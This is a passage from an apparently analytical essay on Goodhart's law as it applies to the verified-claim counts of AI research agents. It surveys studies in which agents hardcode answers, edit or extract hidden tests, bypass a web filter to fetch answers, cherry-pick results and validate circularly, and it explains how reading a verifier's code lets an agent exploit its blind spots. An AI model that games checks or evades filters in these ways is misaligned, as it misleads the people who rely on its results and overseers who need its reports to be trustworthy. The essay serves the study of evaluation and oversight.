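One of their questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of ten answers, the small model scored "A sponge" highest, and the large model also gave it a good score. Of 100 answers, the small model scored a description of a tornado highest, well above the sponge, but the large model scored it much lower than the sponge. With 30,000 answers, the choice for this riddle scored well again. Single questions are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages. The experiment used GPT-3 models,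 which Gao and colleagues considered too weak to manipulate the measure deliberately.

### Acting on the count

Causal Goodhart occurs when the regulator intervenes, rather than only choosing among agents or claims, and the intervention changes the relationship between proxy and goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of somebody who uses a correct model of wind speeds to place windmills, but builds so many that they slow the wind. The regulator can act on a shared cause of the proxy and the goal, on something on the causal path between them, or on the proxy alone, as when a teacher alters grades.

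Suppose careful agents do better research and keep better records, and good records make claims easier to confirm. Careful agents will then have higher claim counts. If the developer adds a tool that tidies every agent's records, more claims will be confirmed, but the research will be no better and the count will be worse at distinguishing careful agents from careless ones. This can happen even if the developer understood the original relationship perfectly.

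The number of attempts is another thing a developer can change. If people estimated the false acceptance rate when each claim had one attempt, the estimate no longer applies once an agent automatically resubmits whatever the verifier rejects. When the verifier's errors are independent from one attempt to the next, it rejects a false claim 20 times in a row with probability 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. The claim therefore passes at least once with probability

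1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

True claims almost always pass within 20 attempts. Of the original 1,000 candidates, the verifier would accept all 100 true ones and about 299 false ones. The count would be 399, which is more than the agent got by adding 9,000 new candidates, and 75 per cent of the accepted claims would be wrong. If the agent resubmitted all 10,000 candidates in this way, the count would be about 3,450 and 94 per cent would be wrong. Even one extra attempt for each rejected claim among the original 1,000 would add 9 true claims and about 18 false ones.

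Independence between attempts is an extreme assumption. At the other extreme, a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same input would go on accepting 2 per cent of false claims, however often the agent resubmitted them. Most verifiers that involve judgement fall between these extremes. Iyengar models this by giving each claim its own probability of passing. If those probabilities average 2 per cent but differ between claims, the chance that a false claim passes within 20 attempts is below 33 per cent, because the extra attempts mainly help claims that were already likely to pass. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, fooled at least six of eight language model judges. An agent that rewrote its claims in response to each rejection could raise the chance above 33 per cent.

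The same concentration of errors limits how much adding more judges helps. A majority vote helps if the judges make different mistakes, but if most of them accept the same wrong answer, the vote makes that answer more likely to be accepted. Iyengar shows that larger majorities lower the attainable precision whenever they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Real language model judges met this condition on MATH-500, but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

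*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied language models that repeatedly wrote new solutions to the same programming tasks. The tasks' original tests served as the verifier, and a much more thorough set of tests determined whether a solution was correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those by weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. Even with unlimited attempts, several weak models could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o, because too many of their passing solutions were wrong.

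Stroebl and colleagues then assigned a penalty to each wrong solution that passed. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though extra attempts carried no penalty of their own, and for some weak models it was zero. Tasks that remain unsolved after several attempts tend to be hard, so a solution that passes later is more likely to be wrong. The procedure does not require the model to know the tests, because they only select from solutions it has already written.

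### A better score for a worse fire model

The worked example shows only that a count can rise while the accepted claims become less reliable. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (Srinivasan and Paragiri, 2026) reports a case in which an agent's score and scientific judgement ranked two candidates in opposite order. Hermes, an open-source agent running on GPT-5.5, had to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns in each region of the world. It could use a fixed set of inputs, such as dryness, rainfall, temperature and plant productivity. The rules forbade singling out named regions, using latitude or longitude, adding outside data or fitting the target directly.

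The existing model predicted too much fire in several regions that seldom burn. Adding a term that reduces predicted burning everywhere is therefore an easy way to improve the model, but it can ruin the predictions for boreal forest, which does burn. The agent proposed two versions of one mechanism, one more aggressive than the other.

| Candidate | Global score | Change in boreal score | Decision |
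|---|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 | Rejected |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 | Accepted |

The global score pools all the regions, so improvements in the low-fire regions hid the boreal damage. Srinivasan and Paragiri compared three set-ups: a demanding prompt that already required regional checks, the same prompt with an added paragraph suggesting ideas from other fields, and an agent supervised by an outside program. In the supervised set-up, the program sent the evidence to a separate judge, also GPT-5.5, and could then reject the agent's choice or make it resume a search it had ended. The program rejected the aggressive candidate. The extra paragraph changed where the agent began its search but not the best results it reached.

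The agent never saw the regional groupings used in the analysis, so it could not have exploited them. It only had to pursue a score that gave too little weight to one kind of failure. A claim count similarly adds results from different fields, so it rises by one if an agent produces 30 fewer sound results in one field and 31 more in another.

This evidence is narrow because Srinivasan and Paragiri present only one clean, certified run, with less complete support from others, and they chose a task whose structure made an inversion likely. They write that the global score ranked the candidates the wrong way round and was not just noisy, but they also say that the gap of 0.0007 between the candidates is within noise. The finding that a large failure in the boreal forest barely affected the global score is more secure. A selector that used only that score would have chosen almost at random between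 a sound model and a broken one.

### Agents that know the measure

Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own goals, and it is the only kind that depends on that party knowing the measure, or at least guessing it well. Regressional and extremal Goodhart require only selection, and causal Goodhart requires only an intervention, so all three can affect an agent that doesn't know how it is being measured.

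Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two main cases. In one, adversarial misalignment, an agent knows what the regulator will select for and arranges for that selection to serve its own ends. For example, suppose a company sells a catalyst and runs a research agent. Verifiers are more lenient on some topics than others, and across all possible claims, this leniency may be unrelated to whether a claim favours the company's product. But if the company submits only favourable claims on topics with lenient verifiers, a funder who then selects the claims that pass will mostly select claims that favour the product. The company can do this without influencing the verifier, as long as it knows where the verifier is lenient.

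The other case is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. Here the regulator creates the conflict by rewarding the measure. The agent then finds and changes a factor that affects the measure but that the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant. For a claim count, this might be the size of a claim or the number of times an agent submits it. A developer who adds automatic resubmission to raise the pass rate produces the same false acceptances even if the agent doesn't know the rule, but an agent that knows the rule can look for such factors itself.

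*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes the adversarial category as too broad to be very useful. The category is broad because an adversary can use any of the other mechanisms. For example, an agent could flood the verifier with weak claims, resubmit them or search for the verifier's largest errors. Someone who saw only the accepted claims might not be able to tell whether the agent had done this on purpose.

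Rewards can also change how much real work gets done. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* models a researcher who divides effort between work that would survive a real check and work that merely looks good. As real checks become less likely, or as tools make it easier to look good, the optimal share of effort for real work falls. It reaches zero once the return on looking good exceeds the return on the first bit of real work. This condition does not depend on how well scores currently track the truth, so it can be met even in a field with a good record. The model describes human authors who respond to incentives, but the calculation would be the same for an agent trained to maximise accepted claims.

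### When raising the count is harmless

Some of these mechanisms advance the goal even as the measure becomes less informative. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) defines four outcomes by what happens to the items above a threshold as the threshold rises.

| Outcome | Correlation between measure and goal above the threshold | Expected value of the goal above the threshold |
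|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

The two columns are consistent in the benign case because they describe different things. If the developer keeps only agents with extremely high counts, the remaining differences between them may be mostly luck, so the count no longer helps to rank them. The group as a whole is still far better than average.

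El-Mhamdi and Hoang used some of these words differently in their 2024 paper, where a strong Goodhart's law meant a negative correlation among the top scorers. Their power-law case, in which the expected goal rises and then returns to the average, is strong by that definition but only weak by the 2025 definitions, because an average result is not the worst possible one.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's main advance is to drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. For a normal goal and a normal error, let *a* be the variance of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance. At a high threshold *m*, the expected goal is approximately

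*m* · (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*).

With *c* = 0, this is the same fraction as in the regression formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the outcome is benign if the goal varies more than the error (*a* > *b*). The covariance *c* then can't be negative enough to make *a* + *c* negative. If the error varies more than the goal, *a* + *c* can be negative. For instance, with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25, so the expected goal falls as the threshold rises, even though neither tail is heavy.

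A negative covariance means that the worst work tends to receive the largest errors in its favour. This is plausible for a claim count, because an agent with few true claims has more false ones that a verifier might accept. Experts could recheck a random sample of each agent's accepted claims to estimate whether true quality or verifier error explains more of the differences between agents' counts.

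Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a strong case, in which a heavy-tailed error tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. Selecting for the measure then drives the expected goal towards zero, its minimum. Oddly, the decline is faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the error's dependence on the goal matters as much here as the weight of its tail. The example doesn't show how often real measures behave like this. Their results also assume that the threshold rises without limit, whereas a real developer stops somewhere. The results don't cover adversaries, so a benign result is no assurance about an agent that can choose its own errors.

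Whether a given increase is harmless also depends on how much harm a false claim does. In the worked example, the 9,000 weak candidates added 81 true claims and about 178 false ones. This is a net gain only if the harm from accepting a false claim is less than about 45 per cent of the benefit from accepting a true one. A laboratory that treats accepted claims as leads for its own experiments might put the harm well below that level, while a hospital that bases treatment on them would probably put it far above.

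## What changes when the system can read the measure

Luck, volume and a developer's interventions can all make the claim count a worse measure of good research, even if the agent doesn't know how its claims are counted. An agent that does know, as in adversarial Goodhart, can look for cases where a higher count doesn't require better research. But agents can learn about a measure in different ways, and experiments on visible scoring often fail to separate them.

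### Four relations between an agent and a measure

A measure can shape an agent that never sees it. Suppose a developer trains many versions of an agent and keeps the one with the most claims accepted by a verifier, without telling any of them about this criterion. The chosen version may have habits that suit the verifier, such as a way of wording results that usually passes. But it has no description of the verifier to work from, so if the developer switched to another verifier, the old habits would persist until further training or selection changed them.

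Other agents can see the rule, either as written criteria or as scoring code. The rule determines how a verifier will judge an answer, whereas an answer key contains the answer itself, and an agent may have one without the other. Knowing the rule doesn't always make cheating possible. For example, Lean's code is public, so an agent can know exactly what Lean accepts, but it still has to find a proof.

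An agent may also infer a measure that nobody has shown it. Models train on text that includes published benchmarks, grading guides and discussions of both, so they may recognise a task or guess what its grader will reward. An artificial-looking set-up can also reveal that a task is a test. This could undermine audits of a claim count. If an agent could tell which claims experts would recheck, it might take care only over those, and their error rate would be lower than that of the rest.

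An agent can also learn the measure from feedback, by submitting work, seeing the score and adjusting. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from the builders of EdgeBench, a benchmark for agents, that agents reconstructed hidden targets from the feedback they received. Agents also fitted their work to random seeds (numbers that fix a program's random choices) that the scoring program had reused.

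### What reading adds

Suppose a certificate is valid only if it meets ten conditions, but the checker enforces only nine. To get a false claim accepted, an agent has to break the one condition the checker ignores. An agent that can read the checker's code needs one submission, while an agent that has to guess, trying the conditions in random order, needs 5.5 on average, and all but the last fail.

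This weakens two ordinary defences. A limit of one submission per claim would stop nine in ten of the blind attempts but none of those by agents that have read the code. An auditor could notice the rejected claims of an agent that searches blindly, but an agent that has read the code may have no claims rejected.

Feedback lies somewhere between the two. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit. If the gap could be in any of 1,024 places, an agent that can test half of the remaining places at once needs ten verdicts to find it, while one that has to test them one at a time may need up to 1,023. A detailed error report can carry far more information and shorten the search.

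An agent that can read a verifier's code can also make the verifier's measured error rate irrelevant. In the earlier worked example, the verifier passed 90 of an agent's 100 true claims and 2 per cent of its 900 false ones. Suppose the false claims that passed all had one particular flaw, which the verifier always misses. An agent that had read the code could put that flaw in more of its false claims.

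If it did this with a tenth of the 900 wrong claims, the verifier would pass those 90 and about 16 of the other 810. The number of accepted claims would rise from 108 to about 196, and the share of them that were wrong would rise from 17 to 54 per cent. If it did this with all 900, the verifier would accept 990 claims, and 91 per cent of them would be wrong. The verifier's false acceptance rate on ordinary mistakes would still be 2 per cent, so a developer who tested it on those would find no problem.

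### Reading and altering

Shao and colleagues distinguish between having information that bears on the score and having control over the score. An agent with control can edit the tests, the data or the scoring program, so its high score may have nothing to do with the original rule. An outsider can detect this by rescoring the work with a clean copy of the measure. Rescoring doesn't help if the agent has only read the measure, because the clean copy has the same gap the agent exploited and gives the same score.

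*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tested the difference on coding agents. Its tasks come with tests that contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by disregarding the instructions. By default, the agents could read and edit the tests. In a second set-up they could only read them, and in a third the tests were hidden. Read-only access made edits to the tests useless, which helped most with models that cheated mainly by editing them, such as Claude Opus 4.1, but other kinds of cheating continued. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero.

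This is a clean comparison, since the models and tasks stay the same while access to the tests changes. But the result for hidden tests is almost inevitable, because an agent that follows the instructions will fail a test that contradicts them, and an agent trying to cheat can't tell which wrong answer would pass. The experiment therefore shows that agents needed to see these tests to exploit them, but not that hiding the tests makes agents more honest.

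### One score, two coding agents

Agents can also respond to the same visible measure in opposite ways. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two agents to write a program for an application that checks people's memorisation of the Quran. The program had to take an automatic transcript of a recitation, identify the verses and split the text between them. The data were 258 recordings from real users. The score was the sum of three kinds of error, so lower was better, and an empty program scored 2.0.

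Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.5, each made three attempts with the same instructions. Each attempt was limited to an hour or 30 experiments. The agents could read the scoring program but not change it. Codex averaged 0.007 and Claude Code 0.078. Lower is better, so on the score alone Codex did about ten times better.

All six programs used much the same general method, and after 13 experiments, when Claude Code stopped, Codex was only modestly ahead. Codex gained most of its final lead later, largely by writing the answers to particular recordings into its programs, which the instructions did not forbid. Its three programs contained 39, 19 and 41 verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none. The count slightly overstates memorisation because it would include any verse number that had a legitimate use.

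Access to the answers made this possible more than the scoring rule did. Whenever a program got a recording wrong, the failure report printed the correct verse numbers. The agents were also scored on the same recordings they were working on, so an answer with no general value still raised the score.

Askarbekuly and colleagues then repeated the experiment with four changes. They set aside 107 recordings for a final test, removed the correct answers from the failure reports, told both agents that the final test existed, and isolated the runs from one another more strictly. Codex's programs now contained no memorised verse numbers. Codex was better than Claude Code at identifying and splitting verses on the recordings that the agents had never seen, with an average error of 0.085 against 0.121. However, one of Codex's programs mistook a recording with no recitation for a verse, which added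 0.5 to that program's score.

The paper's conclusion credits "one paragraph of disclosure" with ending memorisation, but its analysis is more careful. Disclosure was one of four simultaneous changes, so nobody can say how much it contributed. Two of the others would have been enough to make memorisation pointless or impossible. Three attempts per agent on one task are also too few to establish that either agent generally behaves this way.

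### Answers on the open web

An agent that can't see the scoring program can still find the answers if they are published. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciConBench, a benchmark built from more than 9,000 reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that collects and weighs the studies on medical questions. An agent gets a review's question, searches the web and writes a conclusion. A language model then compares the agent's statements with the review. The score, called F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much of the agent's conclusion the review supports with how much of the review's conclusion the agent covers.

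Researchers tested eight systems on 268 reviews published after the models' training data ended. The agents searched for the reviews themselves, despite instructions not to. The researchers then filtered the agents' web access to remove Cochrane pages, search results with "Cochrane" in the title, and anything published after the review in question. Every system's score fell, by between 0.020 and 0.172. The best system, OpenAI's o3-deep-research, dropped from 0.508 to 0.337, about a third.

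Some of that drop may reflect lost evidence, because the filter occasionally removed legitimate material. In a hand check of 150 search results and pages, about 93 per cent of what it had blocked was leakage. The Cochrane authors' own conclusions score 0.95 on the same measure, far above any agent, so even the agents that could reach a review often failed to reproduce its findings.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro got around the filter by recalling a review's identifier from its training and using it to fetch the text by a route the researchers hadn't blocked. They have since closed that route, but they describe the filter as a rulebook that will need to change as agents find new shortcuts.

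Jung connects the look-ups to evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is taking a test. This may be right, but the look-ups alone don't establish it. A good search for medical evidence should find a Cochrane review, and a doctor using the same agent would want it to. The agents broke an instruction, but one would have to examine their reasoning to find out whether they did so because they recognised a test.

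An agent can spoil a measurement without breaking any instruction. Shao and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to produce an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The best known design, with 60 comparisons, is public. The agent submitted that design and the grader gave it full marks, though the record contains no sign of independent search. If the task was meant to test discovery, the mark is very weak evidence that the agent can do it.

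To separate such cases from harmless ones, Shao and colleagues ask whether the set-up made a shortcut available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result received credit. An agent that opens a hidden file but makes no use of it has not inflated its score. They measure inflation as

*G* = *S*exploit − *S*intended,

where *S*exploit is the score obtained with the shortcut and *S*intended is the score on the same task without it. They had a language model apply these questions to 2,385 agent runs from 15 benchmarks. It found evidence of exposed shortcuts and reward hacking in 67 per cent of the runs on one benchmark, Frontier Science, and 67 per cent of the tasks on another, AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, *G* was between 0.45 and 1.00. Those comparisons exist only for some cases, so the range is not an estimate of how inflated benchmark scores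 are in general.

### Shortcuts without a visible score

If agents gamed measures mainly because they could read them, agents with no measure to read should do little gaming. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran eight combinations of model and agent program on 100 tasks drawn from published science, for 800 runs in total. The agents received only the research question, which described the state of the field and the problem it had left open. Another AI agent then checked each run's code, data, logs and report for 45 kinds of failure. On 50 runs that experts had also labelled, its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.75, where 1 is perfect.

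The judge found only one case of an agent trying to manipulate a review score, and Fei and colleagues consider it borderline. However, that category concerns the agent's review of its own work, and the agents were not given the judge's criteria. The result is therefore limited evidence of what agents would do if they could read a judge's rubric.

Other kinds of shortcut were very common. In 69 per cent of the runs, the agent validated its result circularly or took a similar shortcut, such as testing it on data that could not have shown it to be wrong. In 68 per cent, it used a measure that didn't match the one the task called for. The 30 tasks that had an explicit target cannot alone account for these figures. Even if the agent had used circular validation or a similar shortcut in all 240 runs on those tasks, it must also have done so in more than half of the 560 runs on the open-ended tasks.

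On the tasks with an explicit target, some agents tailored their work to the grader. One task required a method that learns from data how to solve certain equations. The task's documentation happened to include the solution to one of them, and one agent submitted that solution without using the data. Another agent's program could have run a real search but returned a stored answer during grading. Fei and colleagues conclude that adding a score changes the form of the failure but doesn't remove it.

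One explanation is that an agent with no visible score still works towards a measure it has inferred. Training may have taught it what a convincing paper looks like, and circular validation is an easy way to produce one. But carelessness or a lack of ability would produce many of the same failures, and this study can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Keeping the rule visible and the test data hidden

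Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave agents a published scientific machine-learning model and asked them to improve its score. In a pilot with 12 tasks, the agents worked on the original research code with all its data, and they gamed the evaluation severely in 5 tasks. Some reported results only for a favourable part of the test data or used the test data to choose a model. Others changed the scoring method or wrote outputs directly into the code.

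For the main experiment, the researchers repaired the code, fixed the data split and kept the test set out of the agents' reach. A separate agent computed the final score, and another looked for misconduct. Four agents then worked on 25 tasks, and the audit flagged none of their runs. The same auditors had caught every known case of cheating from the pilot, so they could probably recognise it. The study comes from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, and it tested Anthropic's models among others, but auditors built on other companies' models rechecked half of the runs and reached the same verdicts.

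The agents in the main experiment still knew which measure they had to improve, but they no longer had access to the test data or the calculation of the score. This suggests that revealing the measure alone may be fairly safe as long as the answers stay hidden. The evidence is only suggestive, though, because the repairs also removed ambiguities and coding faults that agents had exploited in the pilot, and most of the tasks were new.

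### Eleven hours or more than 270

Hiding a measure from an agent with powerful tools may work only for a while. In June 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. On METR's standard agent program, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had evaluated.

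In some of these attempts, the model extracted information about a hidden set of tests. In another task, it obtained hidden code that specified the expected answer. The model could not read the measure when the run began, but gained access to it during the run. A developer who records only that the tests were hidden would misclassify such a run.

The result depends mostly on what METR does with the cheating attempts.

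| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the treatments is satisfactory. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have completed those tasks honestly, which may be false. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It normally counts such attempts as failures, and it concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication,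 though METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

A claim count has less of this problem because it measures output, not ability. A false claim that got past the verifier is worthless even if the agent could have produced a true one. The problem returns if a funder uses last year's count to predict what an agent will do after the verifier is fixed. The funder would then need to know what the agent can do honestly, and the range of possible answers might be just as wide.

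METR also noticed that the model often reasoned about the evaluation environment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggests that monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. A later model that was caught cheating less often would not necessarily be an improvement, because it might have learned to avoid detection rather than become more honest.

### Is visibility the cause?

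These studies make it plausible that agents game a measure more when they can read it. None of them isolates the effect of reading, because in each one, either something else changed at the same time or the design partly determined the outcome.

| Study | What differed in access | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ImpossibleBench* | Agents could edit the tests, only read them, or neither | Almost no successful cheating with hidden tests | An agent can hardly pass a contradictory test it can't see |
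| Askarbekuly and colleagues | Correct answers shown, then withheld | From 19–41 verse numbers per Codex program to none | A final test, its disclosure and stricter isolation came in together |
| Jung and colleagues | Published reviews reachable, then blocked | Scores fell by 0.020 to 0.172 | The filter also removed some legitimate evidence |
| Fei and colleagues | Some tasks had an explicit target | Some agents fitted their work to the grader | Tasks with a target covered different fields and questions |
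| Zhong and colleagues | Test data available, then sealed | From 5 of 12 tasks to no flagged runs | Repaired code and mostly new tasks |

Task type is probably the hardest of these complications to remove. Only some research questions have a score that a program can compute, which is why Fei and colleagues warn against comparing their two groups of tasks. Results are likely to be easy to quantify in a research field with readable measures, and such a field may offer more opportunities for gaming even when nobody shows the agents the score.

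How a system responds to a measure it can read also depends on the model and the prompt. Codex and Claude Code had the same access to the same answers, but only Codex memorised them. Training may explain part of such a difference, since reinforcement learning on reasoning problems appears to make models more likely to exploit a badly specified task. METR thinks its instructions and the exact wording of its tasks may also influence how often models cheat. Comparing last year's model on a hidden test with this year's model on a visible one would therefore show very little about the effect of visibility.

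### The case for telling agents the criteria

An honest agent also has reasons to read the measure. In the experiment with contradictory tests, hiding the tests made agents worse at the ordinary version of the tasks, where the tests and the instructions agree. Read-only access restored their performance. Tests often specify details that the instructions leave open, so an agent that can't see the tests has to guess those details.

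Zhong and colleagues report a case where knowing the measure led directly to a better model. The task was to predict how power flows through an electrical network, and the measure was how far the predictions departed from a physical balance. Claude Opus 4.6 added a version of that measure to the model's training objective, changed some other training settings, and reduced the error on unseen data by 64 per cent. Claude was optimising the measure directly, but this was also good engineering, because predictions closer to the physical balance are better in at least that respect.

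An agent that can read a measure may also find mistakes in it. While working on the Quran recordings, Claude Code and Codex independently flagged the same training example as probably mislabelled and declined to fit it. Human reviewers later agreed and corrected the label. Similarly, an honest agent that reads a verifier's code might report a gap that a dishonest one would exploit.

Some information about a measure could also discourage gaming. If an agent knows that a final test exists and that memorised answers will not help with it, memorising them is a waste of effort. Askarbekuly and colleagues told their agents this, although their design can't show whether it made a difference. In the open-ended tasks that Fei and colleagues set, clearer criteria might have prevented some agents from choosing the wrong measure.

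Both views predict that an agent will score higher once it can read the measure, so a higher score isn't evidence for one over the other. Askarbekuly and colleagues call for an experiment that varies only whether the measure is disclosed. The experiment would also need to identify what kind of work raised the score, to distinguish honest improvement from gaming.

One design would use two verifiers, A and B, each with a different known blind spot. Researchers would run the same agent on the same tasks and randomly assign each run to include A's rule, B's rule or neither. The agent would get no feedback and couldn't change either verifier. Both verifiers would then check every claim, and so would experts who didn't know which rule the agent had seen. If reading a rule helps agents do honest work, correct claims should increase whichever rule they see. If agents exploit the blind spots, runs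 with A's rule should contain more of the errors that only A misses, and runs with B's rule more of the errors that only B misses.

Invented figures for 100 claims in each group illustrate the pattern if both views are right.

| Rule shown | Correct claims | Errors that only A overlooks | Errors that only B overlooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| A | 50 | 15 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 15 |

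If A passes every correct claim, it would accept 42 claims from agents that had seen neither rule and 65 from agents that had seen A's rule. The increase of 23 would consist of 10 correct claims and 13 false ones. B would accept only 52 claims from the agents that had seen A's rule, so a large disagreement between the verifiers would be a warning sign.

Such an experiment would need many more than three runs per group, because with only three in each, even a complete separation between the groups would occur by chance 1 time in 20. It would also need several models and kinds of task, because the answer may differ between them. Another version could hide both rules and allow some agents many scored attempts, which would show how much feedback produces the same pattern of errors as reading the rule.

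## When verification and acceptance are not independent

A claim counts only after a verifier confirms it and a research community accepts it. Suppose the verifier passes 2 per cent of false claims, and the community, judging alone, would accept 10 per cent of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.2 per cent of false claims pass both checks. But if the community accepts whatever the verifier has passed, 2 per cent get through, because the community catches none of the verifier's mistakes.

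"Independent" can mean at least three things here. Two checks have separate errors if a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely, both among true claims and among false ones. A checker has separate interests if it gains nothing from either verdict. It has separate evidence if it can examine something the claim's author didn't write or select, such as the raw data or a fresh run of the code.

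A checker can have separate evidence, no stake in the result, or both. A rival laboratory that repeats an experiment has separate evidence but may gain if the result fails. A language model from another company may have no stake in a paper, but if it reads only the paper, it has no separate evidence. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) describes an agent that checked its own work without separate evidence. The agent, Claude Fable 5, planned a set of experiments, but its launch script left out four of them. It then wrote a program to check that every run had finished, and copied the list of runs from the launch script. The program correctly reported that all 41 runs on the list were complete, but the list was missing the same four experiments.

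### Nine judges, about two votes

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to add more judges. How much this helps depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. Score each of *k* judges 1 on an item it gets wrong and 0 on an item it gets right. If each score has variance σ² and every pair of judges has correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average score is

σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) / *k*.

With *n* independent judges it would be σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges,

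*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

If *ρ* is zero, *n* equals *k*. If *ρ* is positive, *n* can never exceed 1/*ρ*, however many judges join the panel.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items and its best member on 71.8 per cent. If the judges had made the same kinds of mistakes independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29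 of those answers were wrong.

Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. But the effective number was also about 2 when the task was to choose the better of two answers. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

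More capable judges don't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers. Each model chose the better answer more than 90 per cent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. In a panel of ten weaker judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, the correlation was about 0.2, and the panel was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Treating the ten votes as independent evidence made one set of answers look significantly better than another in up to 28 per cent of comparisons where a more careful test found no significant difference.

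Using models from different companies helped surprisingly little. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between models from Google alone, but only 0.07 between a leading model and a weaker open one. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause. In the Purdue runs, Gusev and Bernal Neira had agents on one company's models check work done with another's, which they consider more independent. Changing companies doesn't guarantee separate errors, although their check may have had other advantages, and choosing between answers is not the same as checking a proof.

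Mixing strong and weak judges gives more independent information but not always better verdicts. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker judges to six leading ones, the effective number of judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. On the main dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models from different companies. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel scored higher, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent.

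Correlation matters even more if a claim has to pass every judge. If two judges each pass a fraction *f* of false claims, and their errors on those claims have correlation *ρ*, both pass a fraction

*f*² + *ρf*(1 − *f*).

If *f* is 2 per cent and the judges' errors are independent, 1 false claim in 2,500 gets past both judges. If their errors have a correlation of 0.39, about 1 in 124 does, roughly twenty times as many. The second judge is still useful, because it stops about 60 per cent of the false claims that the first lets through, but an independent one would stop 98 per cent. The 0.39 comes from Kohli's language task and covers all kinds of error, so the calculation is only an illustration.

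### Audits of AI-written papers

A paper can contain real results and still mislead, because its author chose which results to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such problems in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that run experiments and write them up. To rule out memorised answers, they invented a task in which a program sorts strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule.

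To test whether the systems had trained on the test data, Luo and colleagues reversed the labels of a random 20 or 30 per cent of the test items. A program that has never seen those labels can't predict which ones are wrong, so it shouldn't score much above 80 or 70 per cent respectively. They concluded that neither system had trained on the test data.

The test scores did, however, influence which experiments the systems reported. Both systems ran several experiments and chose among them using an internal score that favoured those that did well on the test, even when their training or validation results were poor. The chosen result is therefore probably partly due to luck, but a verifier that reran only that experiment would confirm the number. Both systems also sometimes made up their own data or used only part of the data supplied, without mentioning it in the papers.

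Luo and colleagues then had a language model look for these faults. Given only the paper, it reached the right verdict in 51 per cent of cases, about what guessing would achieve if half the papers were faulty. Given the logs and code as well, it was right in 74 per cent, a large gain from separate evidence that still left about a quarter of its verdicts wrong.

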